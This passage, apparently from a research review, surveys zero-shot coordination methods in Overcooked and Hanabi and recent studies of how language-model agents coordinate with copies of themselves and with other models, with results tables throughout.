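Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce varied partners within a single kitchen. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, repeats these steps:

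1. It picks a few situations from earlier games, such as a cook standing in a particular spot.
2. A helper policy trains by self-play with a penalty for coming near them, and so learns another way to do the job.
3. The main policy trains on the ordinary reward, half the time with its own copies and half with the helper.

Blocking an essential step, such as picking up a plate, would only produce useless helpers. The method therefore comes to choose a situation less often the more that blocking it lowers the expected score.

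Kang and colleagues also ran the other methods. The table gives the average scores when agents from different runs of the same method played together:

| Method | What varies in training | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | nothing | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | partners' seeds and skill | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
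| MEP | partners' policies | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| GAMMA | generated partners | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| Cross-environment | kitchens | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State-Blocked | penalized situations | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

State-Blocked Coordination did best in every kitchen. Without the helper, its score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. The full method did even better in a task where four agents had to reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to divide the goals, and agents from separate training runs often divide them differently. State-Blocked agents averaged 957 in cross-play and 982 with their own partners, while the next-best method, fictitious co-play, averaged 236 in cross-play.

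Cross-environment training looks weaker in the table than in Jha and colleagues' own tests. It did worse than fictitious co-play in three of the four kitchens, although it had 100 times as many training steps. This may be partly because it was tested in kitchens it had not trained on. In Zhang and colleagues' task with two goals, varying the goal positions did not make self-play agents compatible with new partners. Varied tasks can remove conventions tied to a particular place, but not ones that work everywhere, such as always passing on the left.

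### Why OvercookedV2 replaced the old kitchens

More fundamentally, a method can do well in these comparisons simply by giving agents broader practice. Gessler and colleagues showed that much of the failure between separately trained agents in the old kitchens came from unfamiliar situations. In two of the five kitchens, ordinary self-play agents from different runs already scored within two points of their self-play level when paired. Both agents can also see the whole kitchen, so neither ever has to share information with the other.

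Baseline scores also differ widely between laboratories. In Forced Coordination, Kang and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 10 in cross-play, while Gessler and colleagues' averaged 138, and 193 after training from more starting situations. The last score is higher than State-Blocked Coordination's 160. The implementations differ, so the comparison is not fair, but it shows how much a result can depend on the baseline.

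OvercookedV2 makes communication necessary. Cooks see only a small area around them, they can start in random positions, and an order can call for different ingredients. Only one cook can see the recipe. The new kitchens pose three problems, each in a simple and a harder version:

- *Grounded coordination* is Cat and Dog in a kitchen. The cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other, at a cost.
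- *Test-time protocol formation* has no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They must use this feedback to agree on signals during the game.
- *Demo cook* offers neither. The cook who knows the recipe can only demonstrate it by putting the right ingredient in a pot.

Each cell gives the average self-play score, followed by the cross-play score. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

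| Kitchen | Self-play training | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo, simple | 172 / 36 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo, wide | about 180 / 40 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

Self-play agents typically agreed on a code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that unfamiliar partners did not understand. Other-Play improved cross-play scores in all six kitchens, but only to about zero in the first four. Fictitious co-play was the only method with positive cross-play scores in all six, though it scored far below self-play agents paired with their own partners. Its population was small, and a larger one might do better.

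Training from more starting situations had nearly closed the gap in some old kitchens, but it left cross-play scores negative in the first four kitchens here. It did raise the score in the simple demo kitchen, though, from 36 to 112. Gessler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to do well with the button and poorly in the test-time kitchens, but they did not test it.

### Tests with people and human-like partners

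Results with real people have been more encouraging, though almost all come from the old kitchens. Jha and colleagues had 80 people play in two of them. Cross-environment agents earned more with people than fictitious co-play agents did, but less than agents trained by E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner act partly at random and learns to predict its actions. Unlike the cross-environment agents, however, the E3T agents had trained in the test kitchens.

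E3T's agents scored higher, but people rated the cross-environment agents as better partners and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the cross-environment agents adapt more to the person, which lowers the score when the person's plan is poor.

Kang and colleagues tested their method with 40 people, who did not know which agent they were playing with. State-Blocked agents had the highest scores in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth teamwork. The researchers had tuned the method separately for each environment, so a new task might need tuning too.

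Hanabi offers a harder test, because experienced players rely on elaborate conventions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human-like partners from 101,096 two-player games on hanab.live. They trained a network to imitate the players, but it played poorly in unfamiliar positions and lost all its lives in 11% to 18% of games when paired with a copy of itself. They then improved it by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour, which cut these failures to 0.1% or less.

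The finished partners predicted a person's exact move 63% of the time, slightly less often than pure imitation did, and gave hints about as often as people do. They have not yet played with people, so they remain a substitute for human partners.

Developers may train on 1,858 public games, and each agent then plays 1,000 games with the human-like partners. In the two-player results, "best response" means an agent trained to suit a model that imitates people:

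| Agent | Human data used | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, full data | 101,096 games | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response, public data | 1,858 games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 |

Off-belief learning did far better than fictitious co-play, even though fictitious co-play trained with 144 partners from 36 seeds. Training with varied partners helps little if none of them plays like a person. Other-Play's median score is five points above its mean because its games tended to go either fairly well or very badly.

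### The price of avoiding conventions

Off-belief learning's strong result may come partly from a habit it happens to share with people. The agent in the table is level 4, which has conventions of its own, and both higher-level off-belief agents and people on hanab.live tend to play a card when a partner points it out by colour. Level 1, which avoids conventions almost entirely, scored 3.2 points lower than level 4 with Clone Bot. The result therefore doesn't show that ignoring conventions is the best way to play with people.

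Even with a perfectly compatible partner, an agent that avoids conventions scores about three points lower in Hanabi, the difference between level 1 and level 4 in self-play. The loss can be larger when the partner uses a good convention that the agent hasn't learned. Level 4 averaged 14.46 with Rank Bot, while Other-Play agents, which share Rank Bot's conventions, averaged 22.81. But sharing a convention with one partner can make an agent play worse with another, and the same Other-Play agents averaged only 4.05 with Color Bot.

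How much caution is worthwhile depends on what the designer knows about future partners. Training on all the hanab.live games gave a score 1.5 points higher than off-belief learning, but the comparison favours this method because the human-like partners came from the same games. With only the public games, the best response scored 1.6 points lower than off-belief learning.

People often avoid this choice by starting cautiously and settling on conventions as they play. Hu and colleagues say off-belief learning lacks this ability, and none of the methods tested in OvercookedV2's test-time kitchens showed much of it.

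## Language-model agents paired with copies and strangers

Researchers trained the language models in the Kimi K2.6, CCPO and COSAC experiments on their tasks before testing them. A deployed model often has to work without such training, from a written description of the task, with a partner that may run on the same model or a competitor's. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested how well models coordinate under these conditions, using games in which all the agents shared one reward.

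Unlike self-play learners, language-model agents do not train on the game, so they have no chance to fix an arbitrary choice during training. They also read the rules in words. To a self-play network, "cat" and "light on" are input numbers, but a language model has learned that "cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet and that a light can be a warning. Such cues could help two strangers settle on the same convention if both use the same cue.

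### Nine small games

The researchers tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and what has happened so far, then chooses one action. A code agent reads the rules and writes a program for both players before the game starts, so the two halves of its program usually fit together, as self-play partners do. In the prompts, the researchers told both kinds of agent that they would meet independently developed partners and asked them to do well with those partners.

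The table gives code agents' scores averaged over five models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The last three columns pair one half of a program with the other half taken from the same program, from another program by the same model, or from a program by a different model.

| Game | Task | Same program | Same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
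| Cat and Dog | signal an animal once, or pay to reveal it | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | signal the right lever in each of ten rounds | 96 | 76 | 25 |
| Permuted Signals | the same, but the sender can't see which signal a button shows | 73 | 55 | 51 |
| Tiny Hanabi | signal a hidden card; one code is best | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | signal a hidden card; two codes are equally good | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
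| Brittle Bridge | cross a bridge that breaks if both stay on it | −185 | −86 | −147 |
| Narrow Tunnel | swap ends of a tunnel with one narrow spot | −11 | −24 | −22 |
| Matrix Game | pick a row and a column that meet in a rewarded cell | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Permuted Levers | pull the same lever, each with private numbering | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Scores usually fell when the halves came from different programs, most sharply in the first two games. One exception was Brittle Bridge, where some programs broke the bridge even with their own other half, losing 1,000 points. The scores in the same-model column are less certain than the others because they rest on only three pairs of programs per model.

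### Conventions from names and word order

In the game Cat and Dog, revealing the animal earns a sure 5, while signaling with the light wins or loses 10. In one game between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning of the light was better and that signaling was risky. It then decided that turning a light on usually stands for the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, instead called "light on = dog" the natural convention because a lit bulb resembles a warning, and it did not consider declining to guess.

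Code agents often paired the bulb's states with the animals by order. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant cat. Translating the game can reverse the pairing again, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Ad-Hoc Conventions reports that three language models used incompatible codes to signal a blue or red lever with a square or circle. Grok 4.1 Fast matched shapes to levers in the order the prompt listed them, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro matched them in alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 used a square to mean "the same lever as last time".

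A convention that is stable within one model can lower that model's scores with others. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.5 when paired with each other, and Gemini's averaged 10. When paired with programs from different models, GPT-5.2's averaged −3.0 and Gemini's −1.6, the two lowest scores of the five models.

Action labels helped when every model used them in the same way. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the programs converged on action A for card 1 and action C for card 2, and averaged 9.5 across models. A method that ignores labels would choose the safe option, worth 8. But labels can also lead a model away from a higher reward. In another game, agents could match on a lever that paid 1.01 or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid 1.01.

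The same kind of failure occurred in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a playable red 1, but the hint also applied to a useless yellow 1. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would hint only at useful cards and played the older of the two, the yellow 1, and the team scored zero.

### Telling an agent that its partner is a copy

If a model consistently gives the light the same meaning, two instances of it should be able to use the light and earn 10. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling text agents that an identical instance of themselves was playing the other role. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had revealed the animal about 75% of the time. With the new instruction, it did so about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw.

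Coordination got worse, because a light that is always on gives Bob no information. Bob's best reply is to decline to guess, which earns 0.5, so the pair can average at most about 0.7, compared with 5 for always revealing. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had revealed a dog more than 95% of the time. That rate fell to about 50%, and when playing Bob, they guessed more often instead of declining.

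Believing that a copy will agree is different from having a stable convention. Suppose a model takes a lit bulb to mean "cat" with probability c in either role, and each instance decides separately. Alice and Bob then agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², and signaling earns on average

$$10\,(2c-1)^2.$$

This exceeds 5 only if c is above about 0.85 or below about 0.15. At c = 0.7, signaling yields 1.6. Each instance can be right that its copy reasons the same way and still misread the signal, because the same reasoning can give the signal different meanings on different occasions.

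The two instances also receive different prompts, with Alice reading about an animal and Bob about a light. A text agent that sees a dog doesn't have to work out what it would have done with a cat, so it may find "on" a natural signal for either animal. A code agent must write down both cases, which may be why the Alice and Bob programs it writes rarely have this problem when paired with each other.

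*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar instruction to 13 models in single-round games without communication. On its scale, 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all types of two-player game. Smaller models generally did well when both players had to choose alike, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose differently, as in the taxi game. Every prompt said that the partner ran the same model, so these scores don't measure how much that information changed the models' choices.

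### Newer models and more reasoning

More reasoning might be expected to make the risk of signaling clearer. Hayler and colleagues measured how often three newer models revealed the animal at different reasoning settings:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Claude Opus 5 improved greatly, but even at high effort GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because more reasoning more often led it to assume that a shared convention existed. More capable models did not always do better either. Qwen3-14B almost always revealed the animal, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of the animal.

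In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) also found no clear benefit from more reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions from experiments in which people tried to pick the same answer as a stranger. The models often matched or beat people, but relied more than people did on cues such as the order of the options. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled.

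### Shared coordination principles

Other-Play requires designers to agree on a learning rule. Hayler and colleagues propose an equivalent for language models called a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that every developer adds to the prompt. Their handwritten version tells an agent to reject a plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks for this by asking whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use, or whether two interchangeable players could swap roles.

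This worked very well in Cat and Dog. The researchers paired four models in all 16 combinations of the Alice and Bob roles and ran five games per combination. Every game played with the text earned 5. Worked examples of good coordination from other games were less reliable, and some pairs that received them still averaged −1.

The text reduced the failure rate of paired text agents in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. These counts overstate its benefit. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, where agents can learn a code during the ten rounds, Grok averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 without the text. With it, both revealed the answer in every round and scored exactly 50. Only scores of 49.5 or less counted as failures, so the failure rate fell to zero even though the average scores dropped. The version with permuted signals had a similar result.

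Caution also changed how agents failed in Brittle Bridge. Grok's agents stopped breaking the bridge, which raised their average score from −150 to −16. But they more often stood waiting for each other, and their failure rate rose from 14% to 30%. One agent has to cross first, and the text discourages choosing that agent arbitrarily.

Code agents benefited less. In Cat and Dog, their average score with different models rose from −0.5 to 4.5, but the text did little to make their programs compatible in most other games.

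The researchers also had a language model revise the text repeatedly, keeping versions that raised the scores of separately written programs. This produced a one-sentence instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It improved Grok's play as a text agent more than the handwritten version did, although the search had used only code agents and two games. Neither version improved text agents' scores in the small Hanabi game.

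A shared text can also help agents settle on a convention. When Aharon and colleagues asked models to pick the option most culturally relevant to people, agreement among different models rose to the human level or above. This works only if the options differ in a way that people recognize, which is not true of two arbitrary meanings for a light.

### Same-model and mixed-model teams

Agents that can talk have another way to agree on a convention. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden from each. The agents could write to each other freely but had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when a single instance received both partial maps.

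Even copies of the same model could misunderstand each other. In one game, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row then column, while its copy read them as column then row. The mistake was not immediately obvious because the start and the goal were on the diagonal, where both readings give the same cell.

Copies still had some advantage. After adjusting for the models' strength, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower in same-model pairs than in mixed pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other, which a difference in skill alone would not explain. However, most mixed pairs scored no higher than the stronger model did with its own copy, so part of the drop came from having a weaker partner.

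The first message often set the convention for the whole conversation. On a scale where 1 is a solved maze, the pairing of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3, the stronger model, usually began by defining a coordinate system, but when it spoke second it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed-model teams of three with the average score of the same models in same-model teams. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Most scored higher on the basic tasks, which partly offset this loss, and five of the six had overall scores within 0.8 points of the same-model average.

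Results in Hanabi suggest that language models may depend less on private codes than self-play agents do. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) placed one Grok 3 Mini agent in teams of o4-mini agents. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. By contrast, the SAD agents did far worse with strangers than with their own partners. One possible reason for the difference is that both language models learned about the game from similar human writing. The evidence covers only one pair of models, and both played well below expert level, so they had fewer elaborate conventions to disagree about.

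Different models can also do worse together because one of them is less willing to cooperate, which a shared convention would not fix. In the prisoner's dilemmas in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models always cooperated with their copies and with one another, but defected when paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that defected. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that most of the 16 models it paired cooperated no more with other models than with their own copies.
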